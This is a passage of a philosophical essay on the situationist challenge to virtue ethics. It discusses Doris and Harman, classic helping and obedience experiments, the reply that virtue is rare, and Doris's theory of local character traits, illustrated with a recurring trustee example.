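# Rare Virtue, Local Traits and the Situationist Challenge to Character

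## Character traits and the situationist challenge

A character trait is a lasting feature of a person, such as honesty, courage or cruelty. People praise or blame others for their traits and use them to try to predict behaviour. Good traits are called virtues and bad ones vices. Virtue ethics, the tradition in moral philosophy that goes back to Aristotle, puts these traits at the centre of ethics, where rival theories put duties or consequences. It revived in English-speaking philosophy after 1958, when Elizabeth Anscombe urged her colleagues to set moral philosophy aside until they had an adequate philosophy of psychology.

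At the end of the 1990s two American philosophers, John Doris and Gilbert Harman, used evidence from experimental psychology to challenge the picture of character on which much of this work relied. Psychologists had reported that trivial changes of circumstance, such as running a few minutes late, make a large difference to whether people help a stranger. Doris and Harman concluded that most people lack global traits and that behaviour varies more with situations than with such traits, a view called situationism. A global trait is a disposition, such as honesty, that shows itself reliably across many different kinds of relevant situation, including unfavourable ones (Doris calls it a "robust trait").

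### The Aristotelian account of virtue

Aristotle holds that a virtue is a settled disposition (*hexis*) to perceive, feel, judge and act well, and that such a state is "permanent and hard to change". *Character and Consistency*, the second chapter of Doris's book on character, gathers the passages in which he explains what this permanence involves. He says that misfortune may make good people less happy, but they will never do what is hateful or mean. A practically wise person finds the right course in any circumstances, easy or excruciating. The test of courage is the most terrifying danger, because virtue is always concerned with what is harder.

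Virtue requires more than outward conduct. Suppose a seriously ill woman wants someone to hold money in trust for her young son. One candidate would leave the money alone, but only because an accountant inspects the books every month. His conduct would be honest, but Aristotle would not call him an honest man, since a virtuous agent acts knowingly and does the virtuous thing for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) quotes Rachana Kamtekar, a defender of the Aristotelian view, who defines virtues as dispositions to respond appropriately to one's situation "in judgment, feeling, and action". Virtues also require practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life. John McDowell, whose papers of the late 1970s shaped the modern debate, treats virtue as mainly a matter of perception. He holds that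 the virtuous person is reliably sensitive to whatever matters morally in a situation, and that this sensitivity silences temptation. An honest trustee who could borrow from the fund unnoticed may feel drawn to do so, but does not count that as a reason at all.

A virtue also has to be broad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes someone who tells friends the truth but consistently lies to parents and teachers; few of us would call that person honest. Aristotle went further and held that whoever has one virtue of character has them all. One reason for this view is that courage without justice can produce stupid or brutal conduct, so if a virtue is supposed to lead reliably to right action, it seems to need the others to guide it. The view still sounds false to many readers, who can easily imagine a brave drunkard.

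### Three kinds of prediction

Relying on another person means predicting what they will do, and virtue ethicists have a particular reason to care whether such predictions are accurate. The mother in the example can write rules into the trust deed, requiring the trustee to keep accounts and never borrow the money. She cannot write a rule for everything that may come up in fifteen years. Her son may want half the fund at nineteen to start a business, or need it for an unforeseen operation, and the rules may conflict. *Skepticism about Character Traits* (Harman 2009) describes how Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading virtue ethicist, handles such conflicts. On her view, each virtue yields a rule, such as telling the truth or keeping promises, and when the rules conflict one considers what a virtuous person would do. McDowell argued more generally that nobody could write down what a virtuous person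 knows as a set of rules. If McDowell is right, the mother can rely only on the trustee's character where the deed gives no clear answer.

Virtue ethicists have made strong claims about how character affects conduct. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) quotes Nicholas Dent, for whom the virtuous person acts appropriately in "ever-various and novel situations", and McDowell, for whom virtue "issues in nothing but right conduct". These phrases combine several predictions that are better considered separately.

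An average prediction is a forecast of how well someone will behave over many occasions, compared with others. For example, this trustee will be more scrupulous over fifteen years of payments and accounts than most people would be. A single-act prediction is a forecast of what someone will do on one occasion, for example, that she will leave the fund alone next March, when her own firm cannot meet its payroll. Assurance is justified confidence that someone will not fail badly in a new and adverse situation, including one that nobody had in mind when the mother signed the deed.

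Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. One trustee might act well on 98 occasions in 100 and steal from the fund on the other two, while a second might act well on only 90 and send in the accounts late on the other ten. The first has the better average, but the mother would be wiser to choose the second, because she wants assurance above all.

### What Doris rejects, and what he would accept as evidence

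Doris (2002), in *Lack of Character*, gives the name "globalism" to the conception of character that he attacks, and divides it into three theses:

- Consistency: a trait shows itself reliably across relevant situations that may differ widely in how far they favour it.
- Stability: a trait shows itself reliably when the same kind of situation comes round again.
- Evaluative integration: good traits tend to occur with other good traits and bad with bad, so that honesty in a person makes compassion more likely.

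One can accept some of these without the others. A trustee who prepares every quarterly statement impeccably for years shows stability, but he lacks consistency if he also hides a bad investment from the family. Doris rejects consistency and evaluative integration but keeps a version of stability. He holds that people have local traits, which are dispositions that last over time but belong to one narrow kind of situation. The reviewer of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that Doris never gives a satisfactory account of what counts as a situation. The objection has some force, since the line between stability and consistency depends on when two situations are of the same kind.

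Doris bases his account of when we may attribute a trait to someone on the conditional that if a person has the trait, that person will behave accordingly in the relevant conditions. Metaphysicians have counterexamples, such as a friendly person who is too shy ever to show it. Doris replies that he wants standards of evidence and does not need an analysis of the concept. If a man has repeatedly failed to act in a friendly way, the burden of proof is on whoever still calls him friendly.

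Still, the plain conditional is too strict, because an honest person can slip once and remain honest. Doris therefore makes it probabilistic, and then adds a further requirement, since a probability barely better than chance would hardly justify the word "honest". The result is:

P(trait-relevant behaviour, given the trait and a relevant situation) = *p*, where *p* is markedly above chance.

Doris sets no figure for *p* and concedes that the phrase is imprecise. The right figure may also vary with the trait. Loyalty and courage seem to require nearly unfailing conduct, and a few lapses may make someone a coward. Compassion may require a person to respond to only some of the occasions for it. So the psychologist Seymour Epstein's complaint that situationists demand consistency in every situation does not apply to Doris's version.

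A high rate of good behaviour is still weak evidence of a trait if everybody else behaves well too. Someone who chats happily at a party where all the guests are chatting has given little evidence of being an extravert. Doris wants to see the behaviour in at least some diagnostic situations, meaning ones unfavourable enough to good conduct that behaving well in them is evidence of a trait. The mother learns little about her trustee from a month with an auditor in the building, but she would learn a lot from a month in which the auditor has resigned and the trustee's own firm is short of cash.

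### Four experiments

The evidence Doris and Harman cite mostly concerns compassion, because psychologists have studied helping far more than other moral conduct.

The psychologists Isen and Levin published the simplest of the experiments in 1972. As people left a phone booth in a suburban shopping plaza, a woman working with the experimenters dropped a folder of papers in their path. Some of them had just found a dime that the experimenters had planted in the coin-return slot. Of the 16 people who found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who found nothing. Attempts to replicate the study ran into problems, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many other studies of mood and helping have found a similar pattern.

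In a 1969 experiment, Latané and Rodin staged an accident. Participants heard a loud crash and a woman's scream from the next room, as if a bookcase had fallen on her, and then cries of pain. Of the participants who were alone, 70 per cent did something to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did not react.

Darley and Batson's (1973) experiment with students at Princeton Theological Seminary, reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, bears most closely on the virtuous person's perception. Each student had to give a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on the jobs that suit seminary graduates. An assistant then sent him to a neighbouring building to record it, telling him that he was already late, that the people there were ready for him, or that he would have a few minutes' wait. In an alley on the way, each student passed a man slumped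 in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent (5 of 8) offered some form of help, direct or indirect, compared with 45 per cent (10 of 22) of the intermediate group and 10 per cent (1 of 10) of those in a hurry. The last figure is often cited, but it rests on only ten students. Of those about to speak on the parable, 53 per cent helped, against 29 per cent of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, though with only 40 students a real effect could easily fall short of significance. On several occasions a student on his way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the victim. Measures of the students' religiosity did not predict who would help.

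Darley and Batson also asked why the hurried students walked past the man. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them mentioned that he might have needed help, but some had not realized this while they were near him. Under time pressure, they had not seen the scene in the alley as calling for an ethical decision. Others seemed to have decided not to stop, and they arrived anxious and upset. The experimenter was waiting and depended on them, and Darley and Batson suggest that the conflict between helping the experimenter and helping the man explains their conduct better than callousness does.

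Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments in 1961 and 1962. Volunteers believed they were teaching word pairs to a learner in the next room, and an experimenter told them to give a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. In experiment 5 the learner mentioned heart trouble at the outset, and by 270 volts he was screaming in agony and demanding release. Even so, 26 of the 40 participants (65 per cent) continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. Doris reports that when Milgram described the set-up to people and asked for their predictions, they thought at most 1 or 2 per cent would go to the end, and none expected to go beyond 300 volts themselves.

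Experiment 5 is one of many versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 per cent went to the maximum of 450 volts. The rate varied widely between versions, from 1 of 40 when participants could choose the shock level themselves to 37 of 40 when they only read out the word pairs and someone else gave the shocks.

### From the experiments to most people's character

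Doris and Harman use these results to argue first that most people lack global traits, and then that this is a serious problem for virtue ethics.

In stage one, situationists argue that if most people had the traditional virtues and vices as global traits, well-designed experiments would find most people behaving accordingly across the relevant situations. The experiments do not find this, so most people do not have such traits. The argument does not require the participants to be heartless, and they were not, since they mostly helped when they had just found a dime or were alone in the room. But a compassionate person's help should not depend on ten cents or on whether a stranger stays in his chair, and a compassionate person should respond to screams.

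Doris's conditional can give a rough upper limit on how many people are compassionate. Suppose compassionate people do the decent thing with probability 0.8 in each of these situations. If a share *t* of the population is compassionate, at least 0.8 × *t* of the participants should behave decently, so *t* can be no larger than the observed rate divided by 0.8. In the table's Milgram figures, anyone who stopped short of 450 volts counts as having behaved decently, and the easier condition is the version in which participants chose the shock level.

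| Experiment | Decent conduct, easier condition | Decent conduct, harder condition | Largest possible share of compassionate people if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped papers | 88% | 4% | 5% |
| Crash in the next room | 70% | 7% | 9% |
| Hurried seminarians | 63% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Milgram, experiment 5 | 97.5% | 35% | 44% |

The samples are small, the figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, and picking up papers may not be much of a test of compassion. Still, all four ceilings are below one half, as stage one requires. The ceiling from Milgram's experiment is the least secure. It rises to 70 per cent if *p* is only 0.5, although few people would call someone compassionate who went on to the last switch half the time. A fifth of the participants stopped before 270 volts, and if only they count as decent, the ceiling at *p* = 0.8 falls to 25 per cent.

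A follower of McDowell might reply that the virtuous person sees situations reliably even when pressure keeps them from acting on what they see. On this reading, Milgram's reluctant participants saw well enough that they were hurting someone. Doris has two answers. The first is that an account of virtue that made so little of conduct would be odd, since we judge a life by what the person did as well as by what they noticed. The second is that the seminary experiment suggests perception fails too, because some of the hurried students did not take in the man's distress until later. I think the second answer is stronger, though it relies on what a few students said about themselves afterwards.

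In stage one, Doris and Harman conclude that the experiments give us positive reason to believe that most people do not have the traditional virtues or vices. They are not merely saying that evidence for widespread virtue is missing. But the experiments do not show that no human being has ever been compassionate. A ceiling of 5 or 12 per cent leaves room for a compassionate minority, and Doris grants that there may be a few virtuous and a few vicious people. Nor could the experiments show that compassion is an impossible property, which would be a matter for metaphysics.

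Some of the confusion on this point comes from Harman's early papers. In the abstract of the first (1999), reproduced on PhilArchive, Harman wrote that there is "no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense", and a second paper the next year was titled *The Nonexistence of Character Traits*. Ten years later Harman denied that social psychology shows there are no such traits, and claimed only that it undermines our confidence that they obviously exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) points out that denying traits altogether would mean denying that people differ in their dispositions, which neither side in the debate does.

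Situationists most strongly challenge the use of character to predict single acts and to provide assurance. Doris denies that attributing a trait to someone supports confident predictions of particular acts, especially acts that would be unusual in the situation. He thinks it is often safer to guess that a person will do what most people do there. Sceptics about character also contend, in the encyclopedia's words, that good character provides "very limited assurance of good conduct". For the mother, this would mean that a friend's warm account of the trustee's honesty, based on dinners and shared holidays, is little guide to how the trustee will act in the month when the auditor resigns.

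The four experiments compare groups of people, each under one set of conditions, so they cannot show whether some individuals would be kinder than others on average over a year. Testing that requires studies that follow people through many situations, such as Hartshorne and May's work on honesty in schoolchildren in the 1920s. Knowing the situation is not enough to predict a single act reliably either. In the seminary experiment, the correlation between hurry and helping was −0.37, which leaves about 86 per cent of the variation between students unexplained.

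### From most people's character to virtue ethics

The second stage of the argument starts from the claim that most people lack global traits and adds that virtue ethicists need people to have them. Harman argued in 1999 that Aristotelian virtue ethics presupposes that people differ in their character traits and that these differences help explain what they do. Doris's 1998 paper targeted Aristotelian ethics insofar as it offers a psychology that applies to people generally. His later book shifted the emphasis to practice, arguing that if few people have the virtues or can acquire them, virtue ethics may have little to offer everyone else.

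Doris advises people to avoid situations that may lead them to act against their values, rather than rely on character to resist. Suppose a colleague invites a married person who values fidelity to dinner after a long flirtation, while the spouse is out of town. Someone who trusts in character would accept, confident of behaving well, while someone persuaded by the experiments would decline, still certain of valuing fidelity but aware that candlelight and wine may overpower that value. Harman similarly would put less public effort into building character and more into arranging institutions to keep people out of situations where they will act badly. The mother could follow both recommendations by requiring a second signature on every withdrawal.

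Harman lists several theories of virtue that escape the situationist challenge. Judith Jarvis Thomson applies virtue terms primarily to acts, so an act can be kind whether or not the agent has a kind character. Maria Merritt describes a conception on which a trait is a regularity in what a person actually does in a particular social setting, which implies nothing about how that person would have behaved as a volunteer in Milgram's laboratory. Some philosophers treat global traits as ideals that real people may never reach. The experiments challenge the claim that real people have global traits, and the use of such traits to explain real behaviour.

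Doris easily finds philosophers who say so. He quotes at length Alasdair MacIntyre, who claimed that we could explain very little in human life without referring to justice and injustice, courage and cowardice. Aristotle thought that anyone whose capacity for virtue was not "maimed" could acquire it through study and care, and his modern followers write about moral education as though it could bring ordinary children at least close to virtue. Stage two depends on the further question of whether this commits them to the claim that most people have become virtuous.

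## The reply that virtue is rare

Many defenders of Aristotle accept that most people lack the virtues but deny that this harms virtue ethics. They describe what a good person is like and urge readers to become good, and neither requires them to think that many people have succeeded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rarity reply is perhaps the defence that Aristotelians use most. Those who have given it include Michael DePaul, Christian Miller, Rachana Kamtekar and Erik Wielenberg. On their view, an account of the virtues could be correct even if hardly anyone had them, much as an account of good health could be correct during an epidemic.

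DePaul, replying to Harman, suggests that the experiments would not have troubled Plato, because their results are "pretty much exactly what these theorists would have predicted". He does not try to show that anyone has virtuous traits, a thesis he calls more difficult.

### What Plato and Aristotle expected of most people

In *The Indispensability of Character*, Kupperman (2001) finds support for the reply in Plato's *Republic*. In Book II, Glaucon imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and suggests that nobody who could get away with anything would stay virtuous. Kupperman thinks Plato meant his readers to make an exception for Socrates. In Book X, the souls of the dead choose their next lives, and a man who lived decently in a well-regulated city chooses to be a tyrant. Habit had been enough to keep him decent while he faced few temptations, but it did not help him with an unfamiliar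 choice. Kupperman concludes that for Plato very few people are truly virtuous and perhaps few are truly evil, while everyone else behaves well or badly depending on circumstances.

Aristotle also takes an unflattering view of most people. Near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes that the many obey fear rather than shame, avoid base acts because of the penalties, and "have not even a notion of what is fine and truly pleasant". So Aristotelians did not invent the reply to escape the experiments. Alfano (2013) notes in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics* that Myles Burnyeat described as early as 1980 the many ways an aspirant to virtue can go wrong, but Alfano still calls the reply a "dodge".

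DePaul's "exactly" is too strong, though. Aristotle expected most people to fail because they pursue pleasure and only punishment deters them, but nothing tempted the people who left the phone booth and walked past the dropped papers. As Alfano stresses, a temptation is a reason to do what one ought not to do, and moods, smells and background noise are not reasons at all.

Plato's account fits some of the other experiments better. People who behave well mainly to fit in have nothing to guide them when acting well would not win approval. Kupperman finds the same thought in Confucius, who said that the "honest villager" spoils true virtue. The description could fit Milgram's obedient volunteers, or the participants who heard a crash and sat still beside a stranger who also sat still. Plato's account does not explain why finding ten cents should affect whether people help.

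Aristotle's classification of character raises a further difficulty. In his 2003 version of the reply, Miller draws on four of Aristotle's categories. A virtuous person does the right thing wholeheartedly, and a continent person does it despite contrary desires. An incontinent person wants to do it but gives in to those desires, and a vicious person does wrong wholeheartedly. Christine Swanton, another virtue ethicist, takes the intense distress of Milgram's volunteers as a sign of incomplete virtue, and in Aristotle's terms the volunteers who obeyed were incontinent.

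But a continent volunteer would have stopped too, so the rarity of virtue cannot by itself explain why so many volunteers continued to the last switch. Defenders of the reply have to add that continence is also rare, at least under that kind of pressure. Aristotle gives them some support, since he places most people between continence and incontinence.

### A few people, almost no one, or no one at all

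Philosophers who call virtue rare may mean that a minority of people have it, that almost no one has it, or that people approach it but never reach it. These claims have quite different implications.

The claim that a minority of people are virtuous is a factual one. Suppose one person in twenty is compassionate. This is consistent with the experiments, since the lowest of the four ceilings on the share of compassionate people was 5 per cent. It can also be tested. A random sample of 40 people would contain at least one compassionate person about 87 per cent of the time, and any compassionate people should stand out if researchers followed the sample from one adverse situation to the next.

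Kupperman offers an anecdote of this kind. The anthropologist Richard Shweder told him that when researchers ran Milgram's experiment at Princeton, one student walked out at the start, and that the same man blew the whistle on the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. The story is second-hand and covers only two occasions.

Some virtue ethicists' theories depend on the existence of a virtuous minority. Linda Zagzebski explains what virtue words mean by pointing to real moral exemplars, and *Virtue Ethics, Exemplars, and Social Psychology* sets out a version of the reply in which the rest of us improve by emulating a few such people. Alfano cites a study in which Jeremy Frimer and colleagues interviewed 25 winners of a national award for volunteering and 25 ordinary people with similar backgrounds. The winners were more committed both to their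 own interests and to those of their communities, and had integrated the two more fully. But interviews don't put people under pressure, and Alfano doubts that an ethics committee would let researchers systematically tempt and torment someone they thought might be a saint.

If almost no one has virtue, the experiments provide almost no evidence against its existence. If one person in a thousand were virtuous, a sample of 40 would include no virtuous people about 96 per cent of the time. Doris quotes Lawrence Blum, who holds that "it is given to very few to be moral exemplars", however conscientiously others try. Someone who agrees with Blum need not worry about Milgram's results, but cannot use virtue to explain much of what people do.

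Others treat virtue as an ideal that no actual person need reach. Daniel Russell argued in 2009 that the fully virtuous person is a regulative ideal, a standard for judging progress. Brendan Case, in Church Life Journal's *Neither Virtuous nor Vicious*, observes that no true triangle exists either, at least outside the mind of God, and that this does not undermine the concept. Case thinks that some people, the saints, are genuinely virtuous, and compares them with the fastest sprinters. If nobody reaches the ideal, no experiment could count against it, but then DePaul could no longer say that the experiments support what the tradition taught. We also cannot predict, from the claim that nobody is perfect, whether 10 per cent or 90 per cent of hurried students will stop for a man slumped in a doorway.

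Aristotle is harder to place because he writes harshly about the many but also thinks that almost anyone could acquire virtue. These views are consistent if most people could become virtuous but do not. Someone who believes that a minority of people are virtuous can accept this, unlike someone who thinks nobody can reach virtue.

### Virtue as a difficult skill

Those who think a few people are virtuous need to explain how those few become virtuous when most people do not. Lott compares virtue to a difficult skill in *Situationism, Skill, and the Rarity of Virtue* (2014). Few people play the violin well, but nobody concludes from this that good violin playing is a myth or that teachers should stop describing it.

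Russell (2016), in *Putting Ideals in Their Place*, compares virtue to skill in detail. Aristotle observed that people become fair by doing fair things, just as they become builders by building. In both cases, someone starts with a vague goal, such as helping a friend or fixing a wall, and has to work out what achieving it would involve in the circumstances. Russell then argues that the situationist argument proves too much. Situationists infer from the effects of hurry, smells and the presence of other people that people respond to reasons less than virtue requires. But good drivers, chess players and doctors also have to respond to reasons, and people do acquire those skills.

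The comparison also helps to explain why virtue might be rare. Learners need regularities and feedback. Someone learning to drive presses the brake and finds out at once what it does. Someone who gives money to a friend who is short of cash may see him leave satisfied and never learn whether the money did him any good. Russell replies that poets and philosophers learn under equally messy conditions, by taking guidance from others and criticising their own first reactions. He concludes cautiously, speaking of "hope, not conclusive certainty".

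Russell's comparison shows that people can become reliably good at something demanding, but it gives less reason to expect the breadth that a global trait requires. Experts on baseball trivia have superior recall only for baseball, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on moral psychology, and people rarely become eminent in more than one field. On this model, a trustee might become expert at keeping honest accounts but remain careless with the truth elsewhere. Talent matters as well as practice, and training will not turn a jockey into an American football lineman. If people differ as much in moral talent, Aristotle was wrong to think that nearly everyone could become virtuous. There is also no rating for living well like the ratings that show who is good at chess.

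The same entry raises the worry that the students playing guards in the Stanford prison experiment failed to be even minimally decent when they mistreated the students playing prisoners. Critics have since cast so much doubt on that study that some want textbooks to drop it, but Milgram's results support the same point. It doesn't take exceptional virtue to stop shocking a man who is screaming, so the rarity of such virtue does little to explain why about two-thirds of Milgram's participants kept going.

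### Guidance for everyone else

Doris takes the rarity reply seriously but objects to it, mainly on practical grounds. Aristotle says he inquires into virtue "in order to become good", and Doris asks how reflecting on a few extraordinary people helps everyone else to behave better. He also suspects that virtue ethics became popular because it promised an engaging and lifelike psychology, and its defenders lose that appeal if the psychology applies to hardly anyone. The encyclopedia's entry on moral psychology warns of a theory that merely celebrates a tiny "virtue elite".

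Alfano makes a similar complaint in more detail. He lists nine claims that he thinks virtue ethicists cannot abandon, and argues that by appealing to rarity they give up three of them:

- Someone's virtues sometimes help to explain what they do.
- Someone's virtues allow others to predict what they will do.
- Almost anyone can reliably act as a virtuous person would, even without being virtuous.

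The first two survive for the virtuous few, but MacIntyre's much larger claim about human life in general does not.

Blum answers that people can become better by reflecting on an ideal they will never reach. This is plausible, but imitating the ideal does not always bring them closer to it. A perfectly faithful spouse could safely accept the invitation to the candlelit dinner in Doris's example, but one who is only fairly faithful should decline it.

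Russell has a good reply to this. He holds that ideals only show which direction is better, and that deciding what to do requires practical intelligence about what will work. A good coach chooses the best play that the team can run, even if it isn't the perfect play. Aristotle likewise allowed that the best imperfect people should attempt may fall well short of the ideal. So the married diner can learn from the ideal that fidelity is worth protecting, and from knowledge of human weakness that it is better to decline the invitation. Doris could agree with all of that, since he wants people to pay more attention to what is known about human weakness.

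In *How Little We Know About Character* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Miller concedes that defenders of virtue have had little to say about how people can improve their character. He finds only a few philosophers, including Nancy Snow, working on how to reduce the "character gap" between a virtuous character and the one most of us have. On Snow's account, a mother may at first be patient with her children because she wants to be a good parent, and in time come to value patience for itself.

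Alfano also worries that learners of this kind separate the reasons for an action from the motive behind it, a fault virtue ethicists have found in rival theories. A novice trustee does this by handing over the accounts because an honest person would, rather than because the boy is owed an honest accounting. Aristotle can treat this as a stage of learning, but if virtue is rare, most people will never get past it.

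Some prominent defenders of virtue, including Julia Annas and Russell, also criticise the rarity reply. Annas prefers to argue that the situationists attacked a conception of character that Aristotelians do not hold. Russell has himself appealed to the rarity of virtue, but his 2016 paper gives a reason not to rest the defence on it. He warns that if philosophers first construct an ideal and then ask how to reach it, a psychologist may answer, "We don't get there from here." The rarity of virtue does not rule out that answer. Russell therefore wants to start with the kinds of improvement that human psychology allows and then ask which are worth pursuing.

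Critics can combine these points into a dilemma. If virtue remains as demanding as Aristotle made it, the theory has little to offer most people, but if virtue ethicists revise the theory to suit ordinary people, it gradually ceases to be a theory of virtue.

The second half of the dilemma is overstated. Case, who thinks virtue is rare, recommends that most believers rely on what the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls "moral exoskeletons", the norms and relationships of a religious community that support good conduct from outside. He cites Augustine's portrait of an ordinary Christian who is furious when wronged but pardons the offender when the Lord's Prayer reminds him to. The man lacks the virtue of forgiveness, yet one needs some idea of that virtue to see why his pardon is an improvement. A theory can keep a demanding standard and still give imperfect people different advice, but that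 advice has to rest on a psychology of imperfect people, which the rarity reply does not contain.

### Does nearly everyone seek virtue?

In *Can People Be Virtuous?*, Alfano and Montmarquet debate whether virtue is possible. Alfano argues that its rarity is evidence that it isn't. Many possibilities remain unrealised because nobody tries to realise them, but he says almost everyone seeks virtue. If so little virtue has resulted, "we have fairly strong evidence that it's not there to be had".

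How strong the evidence is depends on how many people really try. Suppose a share *s* of the population makes a serious attempt to become virtuous, and that each attempt succeeds with probability *a*. Then:

share of people who are virtuous = *s* × *a*

If one person in a thousand is virtuous and everyone tries to be, then *a*, the share of attempts that succeed, is one in a thousand, and Alfano has good reason to be pessimistic. But if only one person in a hundred tries, *a* is one in ten.

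Alfano treats it as a commonplace about virtue that people typically want to be courageous and generous. They probably do, but people often want an ability without working to acquire it, just as many who would like to speak Russian never study it. Researchers on expertise have found that mastery takes years of deliberate practice, and few people practise generosity in that way. Aristotle would reject Alfano's premise, since he thought that most people have no notion of what is fine and so cannot be seeking it.

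Alfano's argument also affects some claims about rarity more than others. If even a small minority are virtuous, virtue is possible and the argument shows only that it is difficult. The argument is most damaging to those who think that almost no one is virtuous but still urge everybody to try. People who regard virtue as an ideal that nobody can reach already accept Alfano's conclusion, but they need to explain why anyone ought to aim at it. Russell argues that we should aim only at the improvements open to us and use the ideal to tell which changes are improvements.

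Alfano collects commonplaces about the virtues, for example that many people are generous and that trivial circumstances do not affect a generous person's giving. He thinks nothing in the world fits all of them, so philosophers have to drop some. Those who reply that virtue is rare drop the commonplace that many people are virtuous. Alfano proposes instead to drop the ones about consistency across situations and to accept that people are often virtuous partly because others show that they expect it.

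This leaves a choice between a robust but rare virtue and a fragile one that is easier to attain. Fragile honesty would serve the seriously ill mother in the earlier example poorly. If the trustee is honest partly because she expects it, he may not stay honest for long after she dies.

### Virtue that is good enough

How rare virtue is also depends on how good a person has to be to count as virtuous. Kupperman rejects the idea that virtue requires near-perfection. We call someone a good philosopher despite the occasional faulty argument, and he sees no reason to be stricter with "honest" or "brave". He thinks people may approach genuine virtue by degrees, even after some bad choices.

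Curzer (2015), in *Against Idealization in Virtue Ethics*, argues for doing without ideals altogether. He argues that philosophers who use them easily slide into thinking that only ideal virtue is virtue, which implies that nobody is virtuous. He thinks this conflicts with how we talk, since we call people courageous and temperate if they cope well with danger and pleasure, even if they handle money and anger badly. He also argues that we don't need an ideal to make comparisons. Nobody knows what the perfect chair looks like, but everyone can tell that some chairs are better than others. Curzer adds that ideals do harm, because they make some people give up and because others, such as abusive spouses, can use them to make their victims feel worthless.

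Curzer proposes a threshold in their place. A trait counts as a virtue if the person perceives, feels, chooses and acts well enough in the relevant situations. Someone who very rarely acts wrongly can still be virtuous. He believes that by this standard most of us are virtuous in most things.

Giving up the claim that virtue is rare answers the charge of irrelevance, but that claim was supposed to protect the theory from the experiments, so they count against it again. If more than half of all people are compassionate, and only 10 per cent of the hurried seminarians offered help, then compassionate people in that position could have helped at most 20 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, the maximum is 14 per cent for the crash in the next room and 8 per cent for the dropped papers when there was no dime.

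Curzer could say that some situations are so hard that failure is excusable and acting well takes heroic virtue. That reply may work for Milgram's laboratory, where the limit is a more comfortable 70 per cent, but it does not work for a shopping plaza where a woman has dropped her papers, although she was hardly in great need.

He could also point out that the experiments concern compassion, while Algernon's virtues are courage and temperance. Miller agrees that philosophers know much less about the other virtues, but the findings he reports on honesty are not encouraging. In a 2011 study by Lisa Shu and colleagues, people solved an average of 8 problems out of 20 when they could not cheat. When they were paid for each correct answer and could safely cheat, they claimed to have solved an average of 13.22.

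Philosophers disagree about where the threshold should be. In his book *Moral Character*, Miller argued that few people are compassionate or honest. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says he sets minimal conditions for these virtues and finds that most people fail to meet them. Oberdiek (2014), in a review of the same book, thinks Miller's criteria are extraordinarily high and wonders how nearly every moral philosopher since Aristotle could have missed that virtually no one is honest. The encyclopedia entry implies that most of them did not miss it. Bock (2025), in *Virtue ethics and situationism*, argues that the situationist challenge still stands, partly because the two sides seem to differ over how broad and robust a virtue has to be.

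Kupperman's position holds up better than Curzer's because he lowers the standard without claiming that most people meet it. A small minority could be virtuous, just as a small minority are good philosophers. His claim that virtue comes in degrees is harder to assess. If people who are closer to virtue behave noticeably better across many kinds of situation, ordinary people should differ in how consistently they behave well, and researchers can check whether they do. If being closer to virtue makes no such difference, the experiments cannot count against his claim, but it would not help a mother choose between two trustees.

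### What rarity implies for prediction

Suppose that one person in twenty is honest in the full sense and would leave the fund alone in the month when the auditor resigns with probability 0.95. Suppose that anyone else would do so with probability 0.6. If the mother knows nothing about her trustee's character, she should put the chance of good conduct at:

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 0.62

The forecast would be 0.60 if no one were honest, and it is still 0.60 to two decimal places if one person in a thousand is. It therefore depends almost entirely on the figure for people who lack the virtue, which defenders of the rarity reply do not supply.

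The mother would do far better if she could tell that her trustee was one of the few virtuous people. She could then predict good conduct both on average and on a particular day, and have some assurance about emergencies she had not foreseen. But she might not be able to recognise such a person, and the rarer virtue is, the more often she will mistake ordinary decency for it.

Doris advises us to expect people to do roughly what others do in the same situation. A philosopher who thinks virtue is rare has no ground for rejecting that advice about people who aren't virtuous. Kupperman comes close to accepting it. He describes most people as decent enough in familiar circumstances, especially when things are going well, and unreliable in certain other kinds of situation. The mother could use that forecast if someone could tell her which situations make this particular trustee unreliable.

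## The proposal that traits are local

To predict how her trustee will behave, the mother would need to know in which situations he behaves well and in which he does not. Doris thinks such a list describes people better than words like "honest" do. On his view, a person has many local traits, which are narrow but stable.

### A personality made of fragments

Doris's best-known example is someone who is courageous when sailing in rough weather with friends. Webber (2006) points out in *Virtue, character and situation* that such a person could still be a coward in the same weather among new acquaintances. Local traits can be even narrower. Doris imagines a woman who always helps pick up dropped papers when she has just found a dime, and never helps when she has looked for change and found none. Her behavior is perfectly stable in each situation, but we could not call her compassionate or callous.

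These traits need not match one another morally. Doris describes a typical personality as "fragmented", meaning that the same person has local dispositions to honesty and local dispositions to dishonesty. He mentions Wirths, a doctor who secretly treated Jewish patients after the Nazis had made it illegal and who later became a war criminal at Auschwitz, though Wirths may simply have become a worse man. Doris allows that a few people behave consistently across situations. According to Swanson, in *John Doris’ Excellence Adventure* (2018), Doris's examples include psychopaths and the irrepressibly cheerful, and he regards such people as abnormal.

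A fragmented personality can still be predictable. Doris claims that if we had "a reasonably complete inventory" of someone's local traits, we would know quite a bit about what to expect from them. The inventory would be long. Aristotle listed twelve virtues of character and eight of intellect, and the psychologist David Funder prefers a list of 100 personality traits, but Doris suspects even that is too short.

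### Choosing situations

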